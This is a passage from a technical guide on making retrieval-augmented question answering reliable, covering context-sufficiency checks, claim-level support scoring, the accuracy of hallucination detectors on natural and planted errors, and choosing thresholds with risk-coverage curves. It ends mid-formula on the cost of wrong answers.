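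The problem persists in a newer model. Chen and colleagues tested the prompt from Joren and colleagues on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. Their test pairs each sufficient case with a similar insufficient one, created, for example, by replacing a needed passage with a related one that lacks the fact. Luna scored 78.4%, where guessing would score 50%. For a rater that answers only yes or no, this score equals the share of correct labels when both halves of each pair count equally, so it can be compared with the earlier 93%, although these cases are designed to be harder. Most of Luna's mistakes came from giving both halves the same label. Its lowest score was 67.6%, on invented news stories. Of the six collections, these are the most like a company's private documents, because the facts can't have been in the rater's training data, but some of the questions came with as many as 120 passages.

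Chen and colleagues also built RINSE, a rater that needs less computation, from three small models. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a possible answer, and whether the passages look sufficient when read together. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question and scored the sufficient half of a pair higher than the insufficient half 83.7% of the time. The comparison with Luna slightly favors RINSE because Luna's yes-or-no labels often tie, while RINSE's graded scores rarely do.

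A live system has to use that score to decide whether to answer, and the benefit there was modest. When Chen and colleagues placed RINSE in front of the 12 open models, the share of insufficient cases the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. If 800 of 1,000 questions had sufficient passages and 200 did not, the check would stop about 25 answers based on insufficient text and 62 based on sufficient text. It would be worthwhile only if the search returned insufficient passages much more often than that, or if a wrong answer did far more harm than a missing one.

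### Right answers from insufficient text

Joren and colleagues used their rater to sort questions from three public collections, then examined how models from 2024 answered them. The answers to FreshQA questions change over time, and Musique and HotpotQA questions require several facts. In Musique, 55% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the collection includes the passages.

Models declined to answer less often when given passages. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without context and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is expected, because the passages do answer many of the questions. But the models also gave wrong answers when the passages lacked the information needed. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10% of questions wrongly without context and 66% with insufficient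 context. The second figure seems to cover only questions on which the search had failed. Those questions are probably harder, so the passages may not account for the whole rise.

The models were also right surprisingly often. Joren and colleagues give a range of 35% to 62% for the leading models, but their detailed results run from 33% to 61%. The table lists these alongside the results for the 115 cases that people had labelled.

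| Right answers when the context was insufficient | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA | Cases labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 61% | 60% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41% | 50% | 49% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 40% | 38% | 10% |
| Gemma 27B | 7% | 10% | 38% | 10% |

Some of these right answers were lucky guesses, because a model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. In other cases the passages held part of the answer and the model knew the rest. For example, one set of passages listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles, which a model could remember. The rater had also mislabelled some sufficient contexts as insufficient. Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that the models already knew many of the answers. Jain and Garimella's results agree with this, since GPT-4o could answer more than half of the HotpotQA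 questions with no context.

At the published rates, Gemini 1.5 Pro would answer about 646 of 1,000 Musique questions correctly, including 274 (42% of the correct answers) where the context was insufficient. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose those 274 answers.

The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. Joren and colleagues describe those cases as context-dependent, so memory helped little. Of the 52 with insufficient context, Gemini answered 5 correctly and 21 wrongly and declined the other 26. Refusing all 52 would have cut its error rate over the whole set from 34% (30 of 88 answers) to 15% (9 of 62), but would also have removed the 5 correct answers. For GPT-4o, which was already more careful, the same rule would have removed 8 wrong answers and 12 correct ones. These counts assume a rater that always agrees with the human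 labels. They suggest that refusal suits questions that only the operator's own documents can answer, provided the model would otherwise guess.

Even a perfect check would not prevent the errors that models make when the supplied text is enough to answer the question. On cases that people labelled sufficient, Gemini was wrong 14% of the time, GPT-4o 13% and Claude 3%.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

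To keep more of the right answers, Joren and colleagues treated the sufficiency label as one of two signals. The method has four steps.

1. The answering model gives its most likely and second most likely answers, each with a probability of being correct, and the system keeps the likelier one. For open models, which are cheaper to query, the system instead samples 20 answers and asks the model repeatedly whether they are correct.
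2. A smaller rater, FLAMe, labels the context. It reads the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and calls the whole context sufficient if any single piece is.
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past questions, turns the confidence and the label into one estimate of whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system delivers the answer if the estimate is good enough and declines otherwise.

Suppose the fitted formula for the chance that an answer is right is 1/(1 + e^−z), with z = −2 + 3 × confidence + 1 if the context is sufficient (the weights are invented). An answer with 90% confidence and insufficient context gets 67%. One with 60% confidence gets 69% if the context is sufficient and 45% if it isn't. With a cut-off at 60%, the system delivers the first two and withholds the third. A rule based only on sufficiency would have withheld the first answer too, but here its high confidence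 is enough for the system to deliver it. Raising the cut-off to 68% would withhold that answer, so coverage would fall and accuracy among the delivered answers should rise.

FLAMe processes text in pieces, which is a weakness for questions that take several steps. If a question asks when a film's director was born, one piece may name the director and another may give the birth year, so neither is sufficient alone. The published prompt for FLAMe also swaps the definitions of its two labels, so anyone who copies it should correct it first.

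Joren and colleagues report that accuracy among answered questions was 2% to 10% higher than with a system that used the model's confidence alone and answered the same share of questions. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA, in the range where the system was most accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. If that means percentage points, that is 35 fewer wrong answers among 700. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where it was right only 18% of the time and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

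This method uses the answering model's confidence, so it works only after the model has written an answer and saves no computation on generation. It also needs past questions with known answers to fit the formula. Chen and colleagues re-tested the rater on a newer model, but not the rater combined with confidence, so the 2% to 10% figure still comes from tests on models from 2024.

Training the answering model to decline worked worse. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions. For 400 questions with insufficient context, the training answer was "I don't know." After training, the model declined 2% of the test questions, down from 12%, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.

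### What to do when the check fails

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a missing answer from passages that contradict each other. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child et al., 2026) separates the two cases with a classifier that reads a model's internal activations just before it starts to write. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the classifier recognised 90% of the conflicts, while four prompts that asked the model to report them averaged 44%. The test used invented facts, and the method can't be used on models available only through a vendor's service because it needs access to their internals. An operator without that access can still ask the rater to name what is missing or which passages disagree. If passages contradict each other, the system can show the customer both statements with their dates and alert whoever maintains the documents.

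When the supplied text lacks the answer, the natural first step is to search again, because the collection may well contain it. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, and the search finds nothing on allergies. The rater, which here also receives a draft answer, flags the gap, and the system searches again for "rashes". Google reports 90.1% correct answers on 824 questions that need several searches, and accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't isolate the effect of the sufficiency check because the product also plans and rewrites its searches.

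An overly strict rater does less harm in a system that searches again than in one that declines to answer, because its mistakes lead to unnecessary searches rather than withheld answers. The strict rater in *S2G-RAG* (2026) judged 31.6% of sufficient contexts insufficient but passed only 6.4% of insufficient ones. Repeated searches still raise the chance of a false pass. If each round had an independent 6.4% chance of one, three rounds would let through 18% of questions whose answers aren't in the collection. The loop therefore needs a limit on the number of searches, which also controls cost.

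Asking the user helps when the user has the missing fact. If a customer writes "my dishwasher" and the warranty differs by model, the system can ask which model they own. But a sufficiency check may not prompt that question, because the definition from Joren and colleagues counts passages that cover every model as sufficient. The operator therefore has to test for ambiguity separately.

Answering from memory with a label, such as "This isn't in our documents, but generally...", makes sense when the model's training covered the subject well. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) reports that, on medical and Wikipedia questions, strict adherence to the retrieved text gave worse results than no retrieval in 30% of cases. But on the context-dependent cases in the table, the models were right 10% to 23% of the time, which is too unreliable to be useful even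 with a label. A dishwasher maker might allow labelled answers about descaling in general but not about its own warranty.

The system should decline to answer when it has no searches left and the model's memory is unreliable, but it need not decline the whole question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models three-part questions that the supplied text covered only in part. Adding a one-sentence instruction to keep to the text reduced the rate of unsupported claims from 71% to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The pilot had only 30 cases, but it suggests running the sufficiency check on each part of a question, so that the system searches again only for the parts that fail.

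## Scoring a finished answer for support

A model can answer incorrectly even when the passages contain the right answer. A sufficiency check usually runs before the model answers, so it can't detect this error. A support scorer checks the finished answer for statements that the passages don't support.

### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose a customer asks what the D40's warranty covers and how to get a repair, and the search returns three passages:

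1. "The D40 has a three-year warranty covering parts and labour."
2. "The warranty excludes damage caused by limescale."
3. "Book a repair by phone or online. An engineer will visit within five working days."

The model answers: "Your D40 has a three-year warranty on parts and labour, but it doesn't cover limescale damage. You can book a repair online, and an engineer will come within two working days."

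The scorer splits this answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, here by replacing "it" with "the warranty". It then compares each claim with every passage, keeps the best match, and estimates the probability that this passage supports the claim. The scores below are invented.

| Claim | Best passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The D40's warranty lasts three years. | 1 | 0.98 |
| The warranty covers parts and labour. | 1 | 0.97 |
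| The warranty doesn't cover limescale damage. | 2 | 0.95 |
| Customers can book a repair online. | 3 | 0.96 |
| An engineer comes within two working days. | 3 | 0.04 |

The last step combines the five numbers into a support score for the whole answer. Their mean is 0.78, so with a threshold of 0.7 the answer would be delivered unchanged, including the wrong repair time. Their minimum is 0.04, which is below any sensible threshold. A single low score affects the mean less in longer answers. With one claim at 0.04 and nineteen at 0.97, the mean is still 0.92.

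As a formula, the stricter score is

support score = min over claims ( max over passages ( probability that the passage backs the claim ) ).

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) uses this form with sentences instead of claims. Human annotators often follow the same rule. For TRIVIA+, a test collection described in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled each sentence, and the whole answer received the strictest of its sentences' labels.

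If an answer's score is the minimum of its claim scores, one wrongly low score is enough to fail the whole answer. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 40% of ten-claim answers in which every claim is supported (1 − 0.95^10). An operator can reduce this problem by keeping the separate scores and acting on individual claims instead of the whole answer.

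The earlier steps can go wrong too. A splitter that turns "If you register within 30 days, the warranty lasts three years" into "The warranty lasts three years" drops the condition and creates a claim the model never made. A scorer that works with whole sentences avoids this, but it has to give one score to "You can book a repair online, and an engineer will come within two working days", even if the source supports only one of the two claims.

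Matching each claim to a single passage fails when the claim depends on two. For example, "Your warranty runs out in March 2027" might need the purchase date from an order record and the three-year term from the warranty page. A scorer that reads all the passages at once can combine them. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, found that on RAGTruth, a widely used test collection, a fact-checking model that read the full context was more accurate than models that read one passage at a time. However, long inputs cause other problems, as the TRIVIA+ results below show.

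### What each kind of scorer reads

Not every scorer goes through all these steps. Some give the whole answer a single score, and some never look at the passages.

| Kind of scorer | What it reads | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained entailment model (MiniCheck, HHEM, Granite Guardian, HalluGuard) | A claim or answer, and the passages | Errors in subjects or document lengths unlike its training data |
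| Language model as judge | The same, plus written instructions | Plausible additions, especially when the context is long |
| Span detector (LettuceDetect) | The answer piece by piece, and the passages | Errors in material unlike its training data, such as code |
| Embedding similarity | Lists of numbers that represent the general meaning of each text | A wrong name, number or "not" in an answer on the right subject |
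| Agreement between samples | Several answers to the same question | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| The model's own probabilities | How likely the model found each word it wrote | Errors made with confidence |
| The model's internal states | Activations inside a model as it processes the answer | Errors unlike the labelled examples used to train the detector |
| Exact matching | Names, dates and figures in the answer and the passages | A misused figure that does occur in the source, and errors with no figure in them |

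Trained entailment models differ mainly in what they return. MiniCheck scores a claim between 0 and 1, and Vectara's HHEM scores a whole summary on the same scale. IBM's Granite Guardian returns yes or no and can output its reasoning first. HalluGuard returns a label and a short justification that cites the document. All four are small enough for a company to run on its own machines, which matters if the documents are confidential.

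A language model prompted to act as a judge does the same job without special training, and the operator can change its standard by editing the prompt. It costs more per answer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, argues that a judge also shares the weaknesses of the model it checks, since both are language models and favour text that sounds plausible.

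A span detector marks the unsupported words themselves, so an editor or a later program can find what to change. LettuceDetect was trained to do this on RAGTruth's word-level labels. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that LettuceDetect and MiniCheck differ in training data, test settings and metrics, so their published scores don't show which is better.

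Marking the exact words at fault is also harder than noticing that an answer has a problem. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) reports that a newer detector with 2 billion parameters scored 0.689 for overlap with the correct spans (1 would be perfect), while a version of LettuceDetect scored 0.642. On answers from coding agents, the two scored 0.602 and 0.508. Those answers often include new code, which could not appear word for word in any source document, and some of the errors are misunderstandings of the task.

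Detectors that read internal states need a model's activations, which vendors of closed models don't provide. An operator can instead pass the finished answer through an open model and read that model's activations.

### Accuracy on errors that models really made

RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues published in 2024, contains answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models wrote from supplied text. People marked the words that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. The test set has 900 answers to questions, 900 news summaries and 900 descriptions written from business records. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists RAGTruth's four error types: evident and subtle conflicts with the source, and evident and subtle additions to it. The models are old, but they made these errors unprompted, which is not true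 of every test collection.

*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) tests its 4-billion-parameter entailment model on 16,311 claims from RAGTruth. The paper treats "hallucinated" as the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of unsupported claims the model caught.

| | Flagged | Passed | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,266 unsupported claims | 984 | 282 | 77.7% |
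| 15,045 supported claims | 1,396 | 13,649 | 90.7% |

The model passed nine in ten supported claims, but only 41% of its flags were correct because supported claims outnumbered unsupported ones by about twelve to one. If an operator scored each answer by its lowest-scoring claim, an answer with ten supported claims would receive at least one false flag about 62% of the time, assuming the model's mistakes were independent.

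The average of the two percentages is called balanced accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. On RAGTruth, HalluGuard-4B's published score is 84.0%, the same as MiniCheck-7B's and slightly above Granite Guardian 3.3's 82.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, scored 86.1%. Qwen3-4B, the open model from which the team built HalluGuard, already scored 83.7% with the same prompt, so the special training added only 0.3 points. HalluGuard's score fell by 21.8 points when the team switched off its written reasoning.

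These scores don't hold for every subject. Across the eleven collections in the benchmark, HalluGuard averaged 75.7% and MiniCheck-7B 77.4%. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, no model reached 61%, which is not much better than guessing. An operator in a specialist field can expect lower scores than those on RAGTruth.

Two studies from 2026 let us compare different kinds of scorer on RAGTruth. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) tested judges, entailment models and detectors that read internal states, while Răduță and colleagues tested matching of names and figures. The measure here is AUROC, the chance that a scorer rates a random unsupported answer as more likely to be unsupported than a random supported one, with guessing giving 50%.

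| Scorer | Answers to questions | Summaries | Descriptions from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a judge on RAGTruth | 93.5% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted as a judge | 88.8% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| Internal states of Qwen3-4B (best of three detectors) | 88.0% | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| DeBERTa, a small entailment model, trained on RAGTruth | 81.6% | 63.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted as a judge | 76.1% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
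| Matching of names and figures | 56.9% | 57.5% | 66.7% |

Training on a few thousand labelled answers turned a weak judge into the best scorer in the table. But the training and test answers came from the same models and the same three tasks, so an operator would have to label its own answers to get a similar gain. GPT-5.4-mini needed no labels, so its score is a better guide to what an operator can expect at the start. Răduță and colleagues also tested it, along with Claude Haiku 4.5, and both scored about 84% across the three tasks combined.

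### Planted errors and natural ones

Detectors look much better when tested on planted errors. HaluEval pairs right answers with wrong ones that researchers had ChatGPT write on purpose. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the same detectors on HaluEval and on three collections with naturally occurring errors, including their own TRIVIA+. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers to questions on general knowledge, medical papers and other subjects, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters.

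They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of unsupported answers caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Every detector scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, and a model fine-tuned on HaluEval's training examples reached 0.996, but none reached 0.7 on the natural errors. The best result on TRIVIA+ was 0.694, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge. It caught 82% of the unsupported answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. Parchiev and colleagues later trained a judge that scored 0.714 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

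Part of the gap comes from the measure. F1 rises with the share of unsupported answers in the test, which is 50% in HaluEval and 35% in TRIVIA+. A program that flagged every answer would score 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.52 on TRIVIA+. The Claude judge beat that baseline by about 0.16 on HaluEval and 0.17 on TRIVIA+, so the two tests were about equally hard for it. The fine-tuned model beat the baseline by 0.33 on HaluEval but only 0.14 on TRIVIA+, probably because it had learned to recognise the style of answers that ChatGPT writes when told to be wrong, which doesn't help with real answers.

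Every detector did worse on long source texts. On TRIVIA+ questions with less than 1,000 characters of context, the judge scored 0.712 and the fine-tuned model 0.725. Above 5,000 characters, the judge scored 0.621 and the fine-tuned model 0.504. Five thousand characters is two or three pages, so many operators will exceed that length whenever they supply whole documents.

People find this task hard too. The trained annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two of them agreed, which is why each answer received several votes. The judge's accuracy was 74.9%, close to that of a single annotator. Some of the apparent detector errors in the results table may therefore be labeling errors, although voting will have removed many of those.

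Replacing the human labels with a model's labels would be a mistake, because it can make a detector look more accurate than it is. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues scored the detectors against labels produced by a language model, a judge whose prompt included three worked examples had an F1 of 0.929, but the same judge scored only 0.692 against the human labels. An operator who sees a detector score above 0.9 should check whether people or a model labelled the test data.

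### Similar text can still be wrong

Embedding similarity takes little compute and is easy to add, because most search systems already use it to find passages. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "An engineer will come within two working days" and "An engineer will come within five working days" get almost the same list, so a similarity score misses this kind of error, which would mislead a customer.

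Sinha tested a method that sets the score threshold so that 95% of a set of answers known to be unsupported are flagged. On 300 RAGTruth answers, this threshold flagged 94.5% of the unsupported answers but also 87.7% of the supported ones. Flagging 95% of answers at random would be expected to flag 95% of each group, so the score was only slightly better than chance.

The 87.7% figure isn't a result for embeddings alone, because the score was an equal mix of embedding similarity, an entailment score from an older general-purpose model, and the similarity of single words. On HaluEval, where Sinha tested the three separately, each one wrongly flagged at least 98% of the supported answers at about the same detection rate. A 95% detection target is also very demanding. HalluGuard's false-flag rate was 9.3% at a detection rate of 77.7%, and it would be higher at 95% detection.

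Sinha compared the embeddings with a GPT-4o-mini judge on HaluEval. The judge caught 67% of the wrong answers and flagged 7% of the right ones. Sinha estimates that to catch as many wrong answers, the embedding method would flag about 78% of the right ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Sinha did not test MiniCheck or HalluGuard, which developers trained specifically to check claims against documents, so the study's entailment results are weak evidence of how well those models work.

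The same method did better on a simpler test. When Sinha made wrong answers by swapping in the answer to another question, it caught 95.8% of them and flagged no correct ones. Swapped answers are the easiest errors to produce for a demonstration, and they are almost the only kind that similarity detects well.

Some systems in use rely on this method anyway. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers consult railway specifications. The assistant compares each answer with the retrieved passages and replaces the answer with a default message if the average similarity is below 0.5. It also compares the question with the passages, using a threshold of 0.3. Testers of the first release complained that the default message appeared when it wasn't needed, and reported an improvement after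 the team changed the search and the prompt.

Averaging over passages probably contributes to such false blocks. If an answer comes entirely from one of three passages, and that passage scores 0.8 for similarity while the other two score 0.3, the average is 0.47 and the system withholds the answer. Using only the best passage would give 0.8. The mean is therefore a poor choice across passages, where it withholds good answers, as well as across claims, where it lets bad ones through.

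### A confident model is not a supported answer

Other scorers estimate the model's confidence. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Others ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, on the theory that made-up answers will vary. Both methods were designed for models that answer from memory. The theory behind them fails when the model works from supplied text, because it can copy a wrong date from a passage ten times out of ten with high probability.

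Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, showed that even irrelevant passages make a model look more certain. One of their measures roughly counts the different meanings among ten answers to the same question. On questions about lesser-known subjects, Mistral-7B averaged 4.18 without a passage. With either the right passage or an irrelevant one, it averaged 1.08, which means nearly all ten answers agreed. The irrelevant passage had a smaller effect on Llama 2, which averaged 4.25 without a passage, 2.28 with an irrelevant one and 1.17 with the right one.

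The team then wrote down five conditions that a sensible uncertainty score should meet. For example, if a model answers that Manchester United play at Wembley, and gives the same answer after being shown a passage that names Old Trafford, its uncertainty score should rise. Most of the scores fell instead. None of the methods met all five conditions, and they failed most clearly on the conditions where the answer was wrong.

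Soudani and colleagues got better results by correcting the uncertainty score with a support score from MiniCheck. They multiply the uncertainty U by a factor:

corrected U = (1.20 − a) × U, where a = 0.05 × E + 0.05 × S₁ + 0.90 × S₂.

E measures whether the model gives the same answer with and without the passages, S₁ is the support for its answer from memory, and S₂ is the support for its final answer. All three range from 0 to 1. The factor is 0.2 when all three are 1 and 1.2 when all three are 0, so an unsupported answer counts as six times as uncertain as a supported one with the same raw score. For one of the uncertainty measures, AUROC rose from 67.5% to 75.9% on Natural Questions and from 63.8% to 72.5% on the lesser-known subjects.

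These percentages are more useful than the earlier ones because the team checked whether the answers were correct, not just whether the passages supported them. In these collections, support was evidently a good sign that an answer was true. However, the formula assumes that the passages are accurate, and the two models date from 2023. The weakness seems to persist in newer models. When Parchiev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer questions about short texts, the best single uncertainty score reached an AUROC of 67.4% and a combination of several reached 69.0%, while GPT-5.4-mini as a judge reached 84.6% on the same answers.

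Checking whether a model's sampled answers agree did no better on RAGTruth. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, the best-known method of this kind, on the dataset's question-answering part. It caught 92% to 94% of the unsupported answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. Since about 18% of all the answers were unsupported, flagging answers at random would have been right almost as often.

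Probabilities become more useful when a scorer compares them with and without the passages. Bouke uses a small model to calculate how likely each sentence of a finished answer is in both cases. The score is the difference in average log-probability per word fragment. "An engineer will visit within five working days" becomes much less likely without the service page, which suggests that it came from that page. A sentence whose likelihood hardly changes probably came from elsewhere.

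This method reached an AUROC of 72% to 75% on single sentences from RAGTruth, depending on the scoring model. A language model judge was more accurate, but the method needed only about a forty-seventh of the judge's computation with the smallest scoring model. The method is weakest on short factual answers. A scoring model that has learned the capital of France assigns "Paris" a high probability with or without the passage, so the method flags the answer even when the passage supports it.

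### Matching names and figures

A very simple program could find the error in the D40 answer, because the two-day repair time doesn't match the service page. Răduță and colleagues describe such a check for data that a model extracts from business documents. The check adds 0.30 to the score of an invoice total if the figure occurs in the document, 0.40 if it stands next to a label such as "Total Due", 0.15 if it has the format of an amount of money, and 0.15 if it falls within a plausible range. The correct total, €1,234.56, scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the figure fails the first two tests and scores 0.30. The program can also check that the items on the invoice add up to the total.

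A match like this takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and isn't affected by fluent wording. But it works poorly beyond extracted data, as the test on RAGTruth shows. The team wrote a simplified public version of the tool, which matched values exactly or approximately and checked sums. It caught 84% of the unsupported answers, but only 41.5% of its flags were right. Its AUROC was 64.0%, barely above the 62.7% of a version that accepted only exact matches.

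The method's F1 of 0.776 on descriptions written from business records does not support Răduță and colleagues' conclusion that it is strong on them, because flagging all 900 descriptions as unsupported would have given a slightly higher F1 of 0.783. By calculation from the published rates, about 579 of the descriptions were unsupported, and the program flagged about 843, including some 290 of the 321 supported ones. The AUROC of 66.7% shows that the score can separate supported from unsupported descriptions to some extent, but not at the threshold the team used.

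The descriptions in RAGTruth are prose, though, while the invoice check can rely on a label and a format. Operators can reasonably use exact matching for prices, dates, doses and part numbers, where any mismatch is worth checking, and use another scorer for the rest of the answer. Exact matching won't detect a correct figure used in the wrong role. If the answer gave the D40 a five-year warranty, the number five would match the five working days on the service page.

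### Whether stacked checks multiply

Răduță and colleagues argue that several imperfect checks in a row can make errors very rare, because the share that escapes is the product of the shares that each check misses. If two scorers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If they miss the same errors, they still miss 20% together, and the second scorer has added nothing. The general rule is

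share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses.

If B misses half of the errors that got past A, the pair misses 10%.

Using a second scorer also adds false flags. If two scorers each wrongly flag 9.3% of supported claims, as HalluGuard did, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag about 18% of supported claims (1 − 0.907²). Independence therefore helps catch errors but also increases the number of good answers lost. An operator could instead block a claim only when both scorers flag it. Under the same assumption, false flags would fall below 1%, but the pair would miss 36% of the errors.

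Scorers that judge the same answer against the same passages show little sign of being independent. When Răduță and colleagues averaged their matching score with each judge's score, the AUROC fell slightly, from 84.6% to 84.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 84.3% to 83.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. They blame the simple average, which weights a weak signal as heavily as a strong one. That is plausible, and averaging two scores isn't the same as running two checks in a row, so the test doesn't refute their argument, though it doesn't support it either. Bouke likewise found that adding the with-and-without-passages score did not improve the judge or the full-context fact-checker.

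Checks that look at different things may do better. Parchiev and colleagues added a sufficiency check and a support check to an assistant that answers questions from stored past conversations. Without the checks, 37.6% of the answers were wrong. The table is calculated from their published rates for GPT-5.4-mini in both roles, assuming the checks only withheld answers.

| | Wrong answers let through | Correct answers withheld | All questions left unanswered |
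|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check alone | 58% | 8% | 21% |
| Support check alone | 66% | 12% | 20% |
| Both | 35% | 19% | 36% |
| Both, if independent | 38% | 19% | 35% |

The two checks together performed almost exactly as they would if their errors were independent. Accuracy among the delivered answers rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but 36% of the questions went unanswered. When the team replaced GPT-5.4-mini with detectors that read internal states, the pair let through 41% of the wrong answers, against a predicted 38%, so the misses overlapped a little. Neither result shows that two checks are better than one strict check. Testing that would require tightening the support check until it also left 36% of questions unanswered, then comparing the error rates.

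Accurate scorers that compare an answer with the retrieved passages will all miss an error that comes from the passages themselves. If the search returns only the old brochure, they will all pass the expired registration offer, however many scorers the operator uses. Only a check against another source, such as a current price list or a person who knows the product, might catch it.

Before paying for a second scorer, operators can run both scorers on a sample of answers that people have labelled and count the errors that both miss. If the sample has 100 wrong answers and each scorer misses 20, with 15 missed by both, the pair misses 15%, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The same sample also shows how often the pair blocks correct answers.

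## Setting the threshold

Once answers have support scores, the operator has to choose a threshold. Raising it stops more wrong answers but also more right ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that the system withholds every answer that scores below the threshold.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots the delivered error rate (the "risk") against coverage for each possible threshold. To draw one, an operator needs a sample of real questions with the system's answers and their support scores, and someone who knows the subject to mark each answer right or wrong. That person should check the answers against the facts, not the passages.

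The operator then sorts the answers from the highest score to the lowest and works out for each row what would happen if the system delivered that answer and every answer above it. Here is a sample of ten answers, with invented scores, from a model that declined no questions.

| Support score | The answer is | Coverage down to this row | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
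| 0.96 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.66 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.35 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.04 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the curve. A threshold of 0.6 gives 70% coverage and a 14% error rate. Raising it to 0.7 makes both worse, because the only additional answer withheld is correct. The wrong answer at 0.90 might be the registration offer from the old brochure, and a threshold high enough to stop it would withhold seven answers in ten.

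A curve can be compared with two reference lines, one for random scores, which would keep the error rate at about 30% at every level of coverage, and one for a perfect scorer, which would bring it to zero at 70% coverage. If the model itself declines 15 of 100 questions, the curve starts at 85% coverage, and the filter can only reduce coverage from there.

Ten answers are far too few in practice. Even if 100 delivered answers are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A system that is wrong 2% of the time will produce about six wrong answers in a sample of 300, and six cases are little evidence for choosing a threshold. One remedy is to label all the low-scoring answers, where most of the errors should be, and a random share of the high-scoring ones, then weight the labelled high-scoring answers to represent all of them. It is also wise to choose the threshold on one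 half of the sample and measure the error rate on the other half, because the threshold that looks best on a sample usually does a little worse on new answers.

### A commercial setting

Many operators will start from a vendor's default. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS for running language models, offers a check that gives each answer two scores. The grounding score is a support score, and the relevance score estimates whether the answer addresses the question. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the operator can set a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score, and the service blocks any answer that scores below either threshold. It doesn't accept a threshold of 1, which would block everything.

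AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for both thresholds, but only for conversational and reasoning uses on its Standard tier. The default is the Classic tier, which lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The same answer can therefore score differently on the two tiers, and AWS advises operators to retest their thresholds on their own data before switching. Operators can also switch by accident, because a settings update that omits the tier returns the check to Classic. A threshold chosen for Standard then applies to Classic scores.

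A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and AWS publishes no error rate for that score. An operator can measure the setting's effect on its own traffic by having the service report what it detects without blocking anything. A few weeks of these reports, labeled by hand, are enough to start a risk–coverage curve.

### How much a wrong answer costs

The curve shows which combinations of coverage and error rate are available. To choose between them, the operator has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Give a correct answer 1 point, no answer 0 points and a wrong answer −k. If an answer has probability p of being correct, delivering it earns on average

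p − k(1 − p)

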